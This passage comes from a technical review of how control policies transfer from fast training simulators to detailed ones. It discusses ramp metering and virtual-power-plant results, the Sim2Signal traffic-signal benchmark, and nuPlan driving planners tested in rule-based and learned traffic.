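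The safety margin in this explanation is the feeder's unused capacity, not caution in the controller's settings. MPC was the less cautious controller in some respects. It used the full solar forecast and kept no battery reserve above the physical minimum, while every mode available to hierarchical reinforcement learning reduced the forecast by at least 10 per cent and aimed for a somewhat larger reserve. Neither controller's planning model included the feeder's limits, so the policy could have moved closer to them without any sign of this in L.

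This explanation would be easier to test if the team had also reported how close each policy came to the limits in L. They could replay the commands from the fast model in OpenDSS and record voltages and line loads before any curtailment. If the original commands from hierarchical reinforcement learning already broke the limits more often than MPC's did, that would support the explanation. If the difference appeared only after the policy responded to conditions in H, its reactions would be a more likely cause.

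The safety margin only partly explains the poor performance of end-to-end reinforcement learning at the virtual power plant. The policy had by far the most energy curtailed, but it also performed poorly in the fast model, L, where there was nothing to curtail, so it did not trade safety for a good score there.

On the expressway, ramp space is a safety margin because it can hold vehicles during a surge in traffic. End-to-end reinforcement learning produced queues 52 per cent longer than the feedback rule did, and more than twice as many spillovers. The longest closure of any ramp averaged 43 minutes, compared with 25 under the rule. But traffic at the critical bottleneck on the main road moved slightly faster, at 60.1 kilometres an hour compared with 58.4 under the rule.

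The queues account for only part of the loss. Over eight ramps, the policy averaged 52 more waiting vehicles than the rule, but its excess drop was 1,057 vehicles. Some vehicles may have been stuck in the streets behind the ramps, where the queue measurement might have missed them. The team also reported queues only for SUMO, so the ramps may already have been unusually full in L. The evidence for the safety-margin explanation is therefore stronger for the power plant than for the ramps.

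### The language model that lost less than the rule

The method proposed by He and colleagues is an exception to the pattern of larger losses for learned policies. On the expressway, it lost 661 vehicles, 42 fewer than the feedback rule, so its lead over that rule grew from 991 to 1,033 vehicles. At the virtual power plant, its cost rose by 1,737 yuan, 480 less than the rise for MPC, so its lead over MPC grew from 1,012 to 1,492 yuan. It also had the shortest queues and the least curtailed energy, as expected under the safety-margin explanation.

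It is less clear why this policy left more of the margin unused. He and colleagues give much of the credit to how they trained it. The language model proposes eight combinations of modes for one simulated situation. The fast simulator applies each combination for one interval, then continues for three more intervals with modes chosen by a frozen copy of the same model. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the combinations with the best total results. In the expressway task, this accounts for effects over 12 minutes instead of three.

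The team compared this method with a version that counted only the first interval. The longer evaluation raised the score from 16,319 to 16,625 vehicles in SUMO and reduced the cost from 33,582 to 32,679 yuan in OpenDSS. Using a similar amount of computing to run more short simulations gave only about a quarter to a third of the improvement, so the extra computing was not the main reason for it.

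However, He and colleagues do not report the shorter version's scores in L. The longer evaluation produces a better policy in H, but it might have produced the same improvement in L, so the comparison does not show that longer evaluation reduces the performance drop.

The written instructions may also have helped on the expressway. They include a warning that traffic flow can collapse when a merge becomes too dense, and advice to close upstream ramps earlier when there is congestion further along. The model could act on this warning even though the fast simulator does not include the danger. But the instructions were not enough by themselves, because the language models without task training received the same text and lost more performance than the feedback rule did.

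None of this explains the result at the virtual power plant, where the instructions did not describe the feeder. The charge for exceeding the contracted import limit encourages a policy to avoid peaks in demand, which might also reduce the load on the lines. But hierarchical reinforcement learning was trained with the same charge and still had more than twice as much energy curtailed.

### Calibration to SUMO

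For the expressway ramps, He and colleagues adjusted the fast model's capacity and inflow until its traffic flows resembled SUMO's. They used only training and validation scenarios and did not update any policy's parameters in SUMO. Even so, the fast model already contained information about SUMO before training began, and without this calibration, the drops might have been larger. They acknowledge that their result is narrower than transfer to an unknown simulator.

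The ramp thresholds also came from SUMO. Typical occupancy values differ between the two simulators, so the team converted each threshold by matching its percentile among congested readings. For example, a SUMO threshold higher than 60 per cent of SUMO's congested readings became the value higher than 60 per cent of the fast model's congested readings. For the first ramp, this moved the midpoint between the opening and closing thresholds from 0.28 in SUMO to 0.948 in the fast model.

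This translation may favour the feedback rule in comparisons of drops. With its standard gap of 0.10, the rule closes the first ramp in the fast model only when the merge area reaches 99.8 per cent of the density of a complete traffic jam. The closing thresholds for the first four ramps range from 83 to 99.8 per cent. By the fast model's equations, traffic at those densities moves at about 4 kilometres an hour or less. The rule might have scored better in L with thresholds chosen for L, and its drop would then have been larger than 4.31 per cent even if its score in SUMO had stayed the same.

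He and colleagues regard the calibration as neutral because it is the same for every method. But end-to-end reinforcement learning does not use the thresholds, so translating them does not help it. Its policy receives occupancy as an input, and a congested merge can produce very different readings in the two simulators. Unless the team rescaled these readings separately for SUMO, some of the policy's excess drop may come from unfamiliar sensor values instead of lost safety margins. Each of the six controllers that choose modes also receives either different readings or none, but all six act through ramp gates with translated thresholds.

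Earlier work in this field also gave a rule detailed knowledge of the test simulator. *Expert Level control of Ramp Metering based on Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave its feedback baseline the exact parameter values of the simulator it ran in, and the learned policy performed about as well without them. Such a baseline is a demanding comparison for the learned policy, but it does not show how well the rule would perform in a simulator whose parameters its designer did not know.

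The power plant experiment avoids this problem because the team carried over the equipment parameters and mode settings without fitting them to OpenDSS. Its finding that hierarchical reinforcement learning loses more performance than MPC is therefore cleaner evidence than the expressway comparison of end-to-end reinforcement learning with the feedback rule.

For each task, the team chose the combination of fixed modes that performed best in 50 validation scenarios, after trying all 81 possibilities for the power plant and 64 of the 65,536 for the road. They do not say whether they ran these scenarios in the training simulator, L, or the test simulator, H. If they used L, the fixed modes' drops of 4.62 and 7.18 per cent include any loss from tuning the modes to that simulator. If they used H, they chose the modes for their performance in the test simulator, so the small drops are weak evidence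 that fixed modes transfer well.

The same uncertainty applies to the trained language model. The team saved a version every 50 training steps and kept the one with the best validation score. If they made that selection in H, it would be a form of adaptation to H, even though no training took place there.

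## Traffic signals and the separate sources of the loss

The detailed simulators that He and colleagues used for the ramps and the power plant differed from the fast ones in several ways at once, so their results can't show how much of the performance loss each difference caused. Sim2Signal, the traffic-signal benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, avoids this problem by matching its two simulators before changing anything. Policies train in CityFlow, a fast simulator, and then run in SUMO.

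The benchmark covers Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each city has one network with a single intersection and one with several, up to 16. Every ten seconds, the policy at each signal chooses a phase, a set of movements that get a green light together. The two learned policies are DQN and PressLight. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the future reward of each phase and picks the phase with the highest estimate. PressLight works in a similar way, but its reward depends on pressure, the difference between the queues before and after the intersection. The score is the average travel time over one simulated hour. The benchmark comprises 3,760 runs across 33 settings and 18 methods for reducing the loss.

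### Matching the simulators before changing anything

Both simulators use the same roads, demand and signal settings. The team adjusted the vehicle parameters and chose a trained version of each policy that scored nearly the same in both. The remaining differences in travel time range from 0.3 to 19.3 seconds, with a median of about 9. These are small compared with losses of hundreds of seconds, but they can be a significant share of the travel time itself. At the single Cologne intersection, for example, DQN averages 42.1 seconds in CityFlow and 55.4 in SUMO, 32 per cent longer.

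The published drops include this residual. With light sensor noise, DQN's drop at the Cologne intersection is 13.7 seconds, of which 13.3 seconds were present without noise. In a few cases, the drop with noise is smaller than the residual. At the single Tempe intersection, PressLight's drop is 13.7 seconds with the same noise and 16.3 seconds without it.

The match also holds only for the policies the team used to make it. The benchmark includes a fixed-time rule that gives each phase 30 seconds in turn and reads no sensors. At the single Hangzhou intersection, the same rule averages 552 seconds in CityFlow and 277 in SUMO. Al Rafi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators disagreeing under congestion. This affects the learned policies too, because a faulty sensor can lead a good policy into congestion, where the match may no longer hold. Running the same fault in CityFlow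 would show how much of the loss comes from the fault alone, but the team does not report this test.

### How each difference enters

The settings follow the split into observation, action, transition and reward. For observations, the team adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3, 5, 10 or 20 to the sensor readings. In other settings, each lane's detector fails with a probability of 5, 20, 50 or 70 per cent and reports zero for the whole hour. The team also limits detection to vehicles within 100, 50, 20 or 10 metres of the stop line. Four more settings combine all three faults.

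Some of these faults are realistic. The team cites a seven-month study in which a quarter of 2,263 freeway detectors sent no data. Buried wire loops cover at most about 35 metres of road and cameras about 60, so a 100-metre zone is longer than most real equipment covers.

One group of action settings delays every phase change by 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds, as happens at signals that display a countdown. Another group enforces the signal rules used in Tempe and Bullhead City. The mildest version only sets minimum and maximum green times. Three versions ban about 43 per cent of phase changes, and the strictest allows only one next phase. If the policy selects a forbidden change, the signal stays in its current phase.

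The transition settings change how people drive to represent light loads, heavy loads, rain and snow. In snow, for example, acceleration falls from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared, and drivers stop 2.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead instead of 0.5. The reward settings score the policy on an objective it did not train for.

### Sixteen signals in Tempe

In CityFlow, DQN averages 76.1 seconds on the Tempe network with 16 signals. These are its times in SUMO and the resulting drops:

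| Change in SUMO | Travel time (s) | Absolute drop (s) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 5.8 | 8% |
| Noise of 3 | 115 | 39.3 | 52% |
| Noise of 20 | 283 | 206.9 | 272% |
| 5% chance of detector failure | 86 | 9.8 | 13% |
| 50% chance of detector failure | 324 | 248.3 | 326% |
| 100-metre detection zone | 215 | 139.3 | 183% |
| 10-metre detection zone | 866 | 789.5 | 1,037% |
| 20-second delay | 554 | 477.8 | 628% |
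| 40-second delay | 743 | 667.2 | 877% |
| 60-second delay | 526 | 450.4 | 592% |
| Minimum and maximum green times | 87 | 10.5 | 14% |
| 43% of phase changes banned (one version) | 260 | 183.4 | 241% |
| Heavily loaded vehicles | 96 | 20.3 | 27% |
| Snow | 142 | 65.6 | 86% |

The policy still works with a few dead detectors and with slower vehicles, but a 20-second delay makes trips take seven times as long. Limiting detection to a 100-metre zone also causes a large loss, although few real detectors cover even that distance. The policy was trained on observations of the whole lane, which no ordinary detector provides.

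A larger fault does not always cause a larger loss. In these tests, a delay of 60 seconds causes a smaller loss than one of 40 seconds. On the Cologne network with three signals, DQN loses 77 seconds when each detector has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but only 14 seconds when the chance is 20 per cent. Each figure for direct transfer comes from one evaluation, so the losses from detector failure probably depend heavily on which detectors happened to fail.

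The largest drops all occur when traffic gridlocks. At the single Bullhead City intersection, about 1,370 vehicles get through in an hour under mild conditions, but only 53 get through under DQN when there is a 50 per cent chance of detector failure. Once traffic has stopped, the difference between a drop of 1,500 seconds and one of 2,000 is weak evidence of a difference in robustness.

### Which differences cost most

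Delay is the most severe source of loss. These are the medians of DQN's published drops over all networks and settings:

| Change | Median drop (s) |
|---|---|
| Delayed actions | 466 |
| Short detection zone | 322 |
| Combined sensor faults | 252 |
| Sensor noise | 102 |
| Driver behaviour | 76 |
| Detector failure | 69 |
| Restricted phase changes | 61 |

The order depends on how strong the team made each fault, because there is no common scale for comparing 20 seconds of delay with a given amount of snow. The figure for phase changes covers only the four American networks.

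Performance tends to drop most on congested networks. The two Bullhead City networks have the largest drops, and the single Ingolstadt intersection, where trips take only 30 seconds, has by far the smallest. But the single Tempe intersection has some of the smallest drops despite having the second-longest travel time in CityFlow. Travel time is an imperfect measure of congestion because it also depends on trip length.

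Al Rafi and colleagues report that the drops remaining after the best mitigation method in each case agree within a factor of two between DQN and PressLight in 76 per cent of the travel-time cases. For direct transfer, the published tables show agreement in only about 60 per cent of cases. With a 100-metre detection zone at the single Bullhead City intersection, DQN loses 2,216 seconds and PressLight loses 10. The two policies agree more often on delay, in 38 of 40 cases, so its top ranking does not depend on the choice of policy.

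All the runs also used the same random seed. Retraining DQN with other seeds might change the Bullhead City result a lot, and without such runs it is impossible to tell whether the 2,216 seconds reflect the method or one training run that happened to turn out badly.

The loss from several faults together is not the sum of their separate losses. At the same Bullhead City intersection, adding light noise and a 5 per cent chance of detector failure to the 100-metre zone reduces DQN's drop from 2,216 to 280 seconds. Perhaps the noise occasionally makes a stuck policy change phase. Sim2Signal combines sensor faults only with each other, so it does not test, for example, a short detection zone with delayed actions and snow, which would occur together in a real winter.

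### Estimating what changed

The methods that deal best with delay predict what traffic will be like when an action takes effect. Suppose a policy chooses a phase every 10 seconds and each choice takes effect 20 seconds later. At each new choice, two earlier ones are still waiting to take effect. Delayed-Q learns a model of how traffic responds to each phase, uses it to predict the effects of the waiting choices one after another, and chooses the next phase for the predicted traffic. PRLight makes the same kind of prediction in a single step.

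Two other methods test whether the prediction is what helps. Ignore-Delay trains for longer without any delay. Oblivious-Q trains with the delay but still acts on the current traffic. On the Tempe network with 16 signals, DQN's drops were:

| Method | 20-second delay (s) | 60-second delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 477.8 | 450.4 |
| Ignore-Delay | 312.7 | 402.3 |
| Oblivious-Q | 313.6 | 403.5 |
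| Delayed-Q | 19.9 | 64.0 |
| PRLight | 18.6 | 60.6 |

Delayed-Q and PRLight always assume a 20-second delay, but they still work when the actual delay is very different. Delayed-Q beat direct transfer in all 80 cases, which covered every network and both policies, though it recovered little of the lost performance at the single Hangzhou intersection.

Ignore-Delay does nothing to correct for delay, yet it removes a third of the drop at 20 seconds, which is a reason for caution about the other comparisons. Every mitigation method gets up to 300 extra training episodes and is scored on the average of its five best checkpoints in SUMO, whereas direct transfer gets a single evaluation. Al Rafi and colleagues defend this rule as deliberately generous, because a loss that remains under it would also remain under a stricter one. This is a good reason to believe the remaining losses, but it also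 means that some of the apparent recovery comes from selection and extra training.

Reconstruction, which estimates the true reading from the corrupted one and passes that estimate to the policy, has the lowest median drop under sensor faults. Four other methods recover less by converting the readings into a compressed form that is meant to stay the same whether or not the sensors are faulty. With noise of 10 on the Tempe network, reconstruction reduces DQN's drop from 164 to 37 seconds, while the other four methods leave drops of 43 to 191 seconds.

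Grounded action transformation changes the training simulator instead of the policy's input. It fits one model to recorded SUMO traffic to predict the result of each action there, and another to find the action that produces a given result in CityFlow. During training, it replaces the policy's chosen action with the one that makes CityFlow respond as SUMO would. For changed driver behaviour, the basic version recovers almost none of the lost performance at the median. A version that accounts for uncertainty in its predictions does about as well as the other methods, which suggests that errors in the fitted models contribute to the basic version's poor result.

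Methods that estimate what changed tend to recover more of the loss than methods that make the policy insensitive to the change. Al Rafi and colleagues report two exceptions. For driver behaviour, estimating the new parameters works about as well as domain randomization. For restricted phase changes, the best method is domain randomization with a shield, a filter that replaces a forbidden choice with the policy's highest-ranked permitted one. The shield helps in most cases, but with one set of banned changes on the larger Tempe network, adding it to grounded action transformation raised DQN's drop from 80 to 149 seconds.

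The size of a loss does not predict how much of it these methods recover. Delay causes the largest losses but is among the easiest faults to correct, while detector failure causes one of the smallest median losses and mitigation often increases it. With a 20 per cent chance of detector failure on the larger Tempe network, DQN averages 90 seconds without mitigation. The best of the six methods averages 111 seconds and domain randomization 235, despite their extra training and more favourable scoring. All six methods train on data that combines noise, failures and short detection zones, which may reduce their performance more than a mild fault would.

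### An objective that the training simulator cannot score

Three of the reward settings give most weight to carbon dioxide emissions, near-collisions or fairness between approaches to the intersection. CityFlow has no emissions model, and the team measures near-collisions only in SUMO, so some objectives have no score in L to subtract. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore measure regret against an "oracle", a policy they train in SUMO on the true objective for 200 episodes.

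On the Tempe network, which has 16 signals, DQN scores −32.7 for fairness and the oracle scores −16.4, a regret of 16.2 for DQN. DQN's regret for emissions is 0.4. Each score is a sum over all the intersections, so regrets from networks of different sizes are not comparable.

The oracle is not necessarily the best possible policy. For safety at the single Hangzhou intersection, the oracle scores −0.839, while a transferred policy with retraining scores −0.792 and so has negative regret.

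Reward inference is the only method that improves on direct transfer at the median. It runs short test policies in SUMO, uses their total scores to estimate the hidden weights, and retrains in CityFlow with those weights. It also keeps the original policy as a candidate and deploys whichever candidate scores best in SUMO, so it cannot do worse than direct transfer. On the larger Tempe network, its score matches the original policy's for three of the four objectives. The two competing methods have no such fallback, so it is hard to attribute all of reward inference's advantage to the estimated weights.

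The team also corrected the fairness objective, which originally measured how evenly the signals served each approach. Gridlock scored well on this measure because the signals served every approach equally poorly. To stop policies from exploiting this, the team added a penalty for waiting.

### Rules under the same faults

The benchmark also tests the fixed-time rule and a max-pressure rule, which always switches to the phase with the highest pressure. Neither is matched across the simulators, so the fair comparison is between travel times in SUMO. These are the times, in seconds, for the Tempe network with 16 signals:

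| Change in SUMO | DQN | PressLight | Fixed-time | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 3 | 115 | 217 | 133 | 92 |
| Noise of 20 | 283 | 234 | 133 | 98 |
| 50% chance of detector failure | 324 | 340 | 133 | 226 |
| 70% chance of detector failure | 421 | 246 | 133 | 789 |
| 10-metre detection zone | 866 | 912 | 133 | 507 |
| 20-second delay | 554 | 476 | Not tested | 582 |
| Snow | 142 | 180 | 162 | 160 |

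The fixed-time rule doesn't use the sensors, so their faults cannot affect it. It is much slower than DQN when the sensors work (133 seconds against 82), but it beats DQN in 12 of the 16 settings with sensor faults. Max-pressure is barely affected by noise, but does worse than either learned policy when most detectors fail.

Delay hurts max-pressure about as much as it hurts the learned policies. Max-pressure isn't trained in a simulator, so much of the loss from delay must come from responding to traffic conditions that have since changed. Comparing the learned policies only with the fixed-time rule would have made delay look like a weakness of learning.

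Snow slows traffic under any controller, and the slowdown under the fixed-time rule is a rough measure of this effect. When conditions in SUMO change from normal to snow, DQN's travel time rises by more than the rule's on seven of the ten networks. On the larger Tempe network, travel time rises by 60 seconds under DQN and 29 seconds under the rule, although DQN remains faster. At the single Tempe intersection, it rises from 151 to 1,179 seconds under DQN and from 198 to 221 seconds under the rule.

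The rule can also lose far more than DQN. Banning one set of phase changes at that intersection raises the rule's travel time from 198 to 921 seconds, and DQN's from 151 to 187. Presumably the rule's fixed order includes a banned change, so the signal repeatedly stays on one phase until the maximum green time runs out.

Giving every phase thirty seconds is a weak baseline, since traffic engineers normally adjust the times to demand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a stronger one, an optimised actuated controller, which adjusts green times as detectors register vehicles. At one simulated intersection, the learned policy reduced delays by 11 to 31 per cent, depending on the direction of travel. A policy trained on several demand patterns also beat the actuated controller under very different patterns. The experiment did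 not include faulty sensors.

An older experiment had a result more favourable to learning. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), sensors failed in bursts averaging 20 time steps, and about 16 per cent of readings were lost. The learned policy did slightly worse than with working sensors but still clearly beat fixed-time and actuated controllers that received perfect data. Its input used the highest reading from a group of lanes, so one failed detector often left the input unchanged. When the failure removed the combined reading, the policy did significantly worse. Sim2Signal's detectors stay broken for the whole hour, which is a harder test than a short burst.

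## Driving planners and a case where rule-based methods lose more

Rule-based controllers can also depend on the simulator their designers used, and driving planners are a clear example. A planner chooses the path and speed of one self-driving car, called the ego vehicle, while the simulator moves all the others. Many simulators move them with a simple handwritten rule, and some of the strongest planners contain the same rule. When researchers replaced the simulator's rule with a traffic model learned from recordings, the rule-based planners scored lower, while most of the learned planners scored higher.

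### How nuPlan simulates and scores driving

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each simulated scene starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. The planner repeatedly proposes a path, a tracking controller converts it into steering and acceleration, and a simple motion model computes the car's next position.

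The closed-loop score for a scene, here on a scale from 0 to 100, is

$$S = 100 \times \prod_k m_k \times \frac{5\,s_{ttc} + 5\,s_{progress} + 4\,s_{speed} + 2\,s_{comfort}}{16}$$

The multipliers $m_k$ penalise at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. Any of them can reduce the score to zero. The other terms lie between 0 and 1 and cover time to collision, progress along the route, speed limits and comfort. A car that gets 0.6 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 87.5.

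The simulator can move the surrounding cars in two ways. In replayed traffic, every car repeats its recorded movements, even if the ego vehicle is now in the way. In reactive traffic, each car follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

$$\text{acceleration} = a\left(1 - \frac{v^4}{v_0^4} - \frac{g_0^2}{g^2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $g$ the gap to the car ahead and $g_0$ the desired gap. The fourth power in the speed term is the usual choice. A car at half its desired speed and twice its desired gap accelerates at 69 per cent of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the desired one while the speed stays the same, the car brakes slightly. As Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality*, IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes.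 Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded movements in both modes.

### A planner that contains the traffic rule

IDM can also drive the ego vehicle, and nuPlan includes it as a basic planner. PDM-Closed, a stronger planner, builds on the same rule. According to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), it first finds a sequence of lane centre lines to follow, then uses IDM to generate 15 proposals, one for each combination of five target speeds and three lateral positions. The speeds range from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, and the positions are the centre line and one metre to either side of it.

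PDM-Closed simulates each proposal internally, using the same kinds of tracking controller and motion model as nuPlan and assuming that other road users keep their current velocity. It scores the results for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, then follows the best proposal unless it predicts a collision within two seconds, in which case it brakes hard. It resembles model predictive control because it replans continually with an explicit model.

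PDM-Closed therefore shares more with nuPlan than just the car-following rule. Its internal score resembles the benchmark's, and Le Large and colleagues say its design aims to maximise performance in nuPlan's closed-loop test. It predicts the other cars' motion by assuming constant velocity instead of using IDM, but this forecast should work well when those cars stay in their lanes and drive smoothly.

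### Rules led the benchmark until 2025

In the original nuPlan results, the rule-based IDM planner scored 76 in reactive traffic, while UrbanDriver, which learned to imitate human drivers, scored 67. UrbanDriver was much better at predicting what the human driver did next, but small errors led it into situations that were not in its training data. Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded that sufficiently sophisticated rules still outperformed purely learned planners. They also warned that the IDM planner might have an "unfair advantage" in IDM traffic, because both relied on similar assumptions about how vehicles behave.

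The first purely learned planner reported to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic came in April 2025, from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*. They trained CaRL by reinforcement learning. These are its scores on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes:

| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.13 |
| CaRL, main version | 91.25 | 90.60 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | 93.87 | 93.12 |

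Only the tuned version of CaRL beat PDM-Closed. Its reward weighted progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as the benchmark, and it trained on twice as much simulated driving. Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend this reward in general, because it worked worse in the CARLA simulator. They also trained CaRL in IDM traffic half the time, so the learned planner that beat PDM-Closed had adapted to the same IDM traffic and the same benchmark score.

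GIGAFLOW, a learned planner from about the same time, scored 93.8 in IDM traffic after training in a different simulator, where copies of the policy drove all the cars. The transfer succeeded, but training took about a trillion samples, compared with a billion for the tuned CaRL.

### Learned traffic in nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, November 2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model. The model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples of vehicle movements, and can then generate new movements from noise. It updates these movements ten times a second in response to the ego vehicle. To save computing time, the model controls only the vehicles likely to interact most with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and direction. The others replay the recording.

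The team compared both kinds of traffic with recorded traffic on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes:

| Measure | Recorded | IDM | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from recorded times to collision (× 100) | | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Variety of movements (entropy) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions between other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
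| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

The learned traffic is closer to the recordings on every measure. IDM cars stay on the road and rarely hit each other, but their times to collision are unusually long and their movements are less varied. In one example at a junction, an IDM car holds rigidly to its lane centre and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, while the learned car adjusts its turn to avoid a conflict.

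Diffusion-Planner, which imitates human drivers, drove the ego vehicle in these measurements. They therefore show that the traffic looks realistic around a car that drives much like the recorded one, but give less evidence of how the traffic would respond to a car that does something unusual. *ReactSim-Bench* provides 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording in speed, direction or position. Running nuPlan-R's traffic model on them would help test this.

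### The ranking reverses on hard scenes

Peng and colleagues then ran the same planners, unchanged, in both kinds of traffic. PDM-Hybrid is PDM-Closed with a learned correction, and log replay repeats the recorded human driver's path. These are the scores on the hard set:

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Human | 68.80 | 85.85 | +17.05 | +24.8% |
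| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 | −4.77 | −7.7% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 | −7.86 | −10.5% |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 76.07 | 67.44 | −8.63 | −11.3% |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.80 | 46.13 | +3.33 | +7.8% |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.06 | 55.71 | +6.65 | +13.6% |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 | 51.12 | −1.32 | −2.5% |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 | +13.07 | +21.7% |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 | +6.87 | +10.0% |

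PDM-Closed leads Diffusion-Planner by 6.36 points in IDM traffic but trails it by 8.37 in learned traffic. Diffusion-Planner's excess drop relative to PDM-Closed is therefore −14.73 points. PlanTF rises from fifth to second among the eight planners, and the rank correlation between the two simulators is 0.71.

PDM-Closed scores lower than PlanTF in learned traffic because it earns fewer points in the scenes where it does not fail totally. In scenes with a score above zero, it averages about 83 points and PlanTF about 92. It avoids a score of zero slightly more often, in 80.9 per cent of scenes compared with 79.4 per cent for PlanTF. All of PDM-Closed's main component scores exceed 0.5 in only 47 per cent of scenes, compared with 67 per cent for PlanTF.

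On Test14-random, a set of scenes drawn at random from the same 14 types, the ranking does not change. PDM-Closed falls from 91.64 to 90.62 and remains first, while Diffusion-Planner rises from 83.21 to 88.46. The IDM planner loses 1.67 points, but this may not mean much, because two papers differ by more than that on its score in IDM traffic. *MDG* (2025) lists the score as 74.42, whereas Peng and colleagues obtained 72.42.

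Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefited from the simple IDM traffic and that the new traffic gives a fairer test. All three planners that use IDM did worse in the new traffic, which is consistent with the first claim. The second claim needs more evidence, because the new traffic may favour certain planners too.

### Why a replayed human gains 17 points

Log replay, which does not react to anything, gains the most, at 17 points. The human driver's path is the same in both simulators, so the whole gain comes from the difference in traffic.

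Jaeger and colleagues' results help explain it. On Val14, log replay scores 93.5 when the other cars also replay their recorded movements, but 80.3 in IDM traffic. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions falls from 98.8 to 85.6. The human driver timed every move around the recorded cars, and IDM puts those cars in different places. A traffic model that keeps the cars near their recorded positions makes the human's path safe again.

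The learned traffic in nuPlan-R seems to do this. On the random set, its scores can be compared with those that *MDG* lists for the two standard kinds of traffic:

| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 70.39 | 74.42 | 70.75 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.05 | 91.63 | 90.62 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 89.19 | 82.93 | 88.46 |

Each planner's score in nuPlan-R is within 0.8 points of its score in replayed traffic. Diffusion-Planner's scores on the hard set are also close, at 75.70 in nuPlan-R and, according to *ExecDiffuser* (2026), 75.99 in replayed traffic. Many cars in nuPlan-R replay the recording, which must explain some of the similarity. nuPlan-R's diffusion model also receives a goal for each vehicle it moves. If these goals come from the recording, they would keep the simulated cars close to it too. Another possibility is that real drivers would have behaved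 much as they did in the recording, so a realistic model should give similar results.

Either way, the change of traffic favours planners that imitate recorded drivers. They learned from recorded traffic, so IDM traffic is unfamiliar to them and nuPlan-R is closer to their training data. The opposite applies to PDM-Closed, which was designed for nuPlan's closed-loop test. Treating IDM traffic as the training simulator, L, therefore suits rule-based planners better than learned ones. The negative excess drop doesn't show that learned planners cope better with a simulator they have never seen.

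Results for CaRL, which is learned but does not imitate recordings, support this explanation. When Val14 traffic changes from replayed to IDM, PlanTF loses 8.5 points and Diffusion-Planner loses 6.9, while PDM-Closed and both versions of CaRL lose less than one point each. CaRL had trained in both kinds of traffic, so its stability is not surprising. The nuPlan-R experiment does not include CaRL. If CaRL lost points there as PDM-Closed did, that would suggest the benefit comes from imitating recorded drivers rather than from learning in general.

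Imitation doesn't guarantee a gain, since RasterModel lost 1.32 points on the hard set and 2.36 on the random set. The hard set has at most 280 scenes, so RasterModel's loss there equals about four scenes going from a full score to zero, compared with 22 for PDM-Closed.

### How the hard scenes were chosen

The reversal occurs only on the hard set. According to *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers built this set by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and keeping the 20 on which it performed worst. PDM-Closed is therefore at a disadvantage that no other planner has. Selecting the scenes by another planner's performance might give a different ranking.

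The selection could also have affected the size of the drop. If the researchers chose the scenes based on PDM-Closed's results in replayed traffic, the planner should do particularly badly in similar traffic, such as nuPlan-R's. If they used its results in IDM traffic, some of the bad ones would have been due to chance timing, and its score should have risen when the traffic changed, so the true effect of the new traffic would be larger than the measured drop.

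Some failures on these scenes also have little to do with using rules. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and it fixes its possible paths at the start of a scene, so a parked van can block it permanently. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) attributes PDM-Closed's poor results on hard scenes to such design choices. The paper's own planner, RAD, adds lane changes, searches for new paths at every step and relaxes some traffic rules when it is stuck. It achieved the best results of any rule-based planner on Test14-hard, though it also uses manoeuvres from recorded driving.

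### Later tests with other traffic

The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, May 2026) is a broader test of the claim that realistic traffic hurts rule-based planners and helps learned ones. It ran several planners in several kinds of traffic, using 1,000 highly interactive scenes and 1,000 random ones from Waymo's recordings. SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic, served as both traffic and a planner. PPO is a policy trained by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of itself. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a planner scores 0 on any scene where it doesn't reach its goal.

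| Scenes | Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic | PPO traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | IDM | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| Interactive | PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 29.2 |
| Interactive | SMART | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 33.8 |
| Interactive | PPO | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 59.5 |
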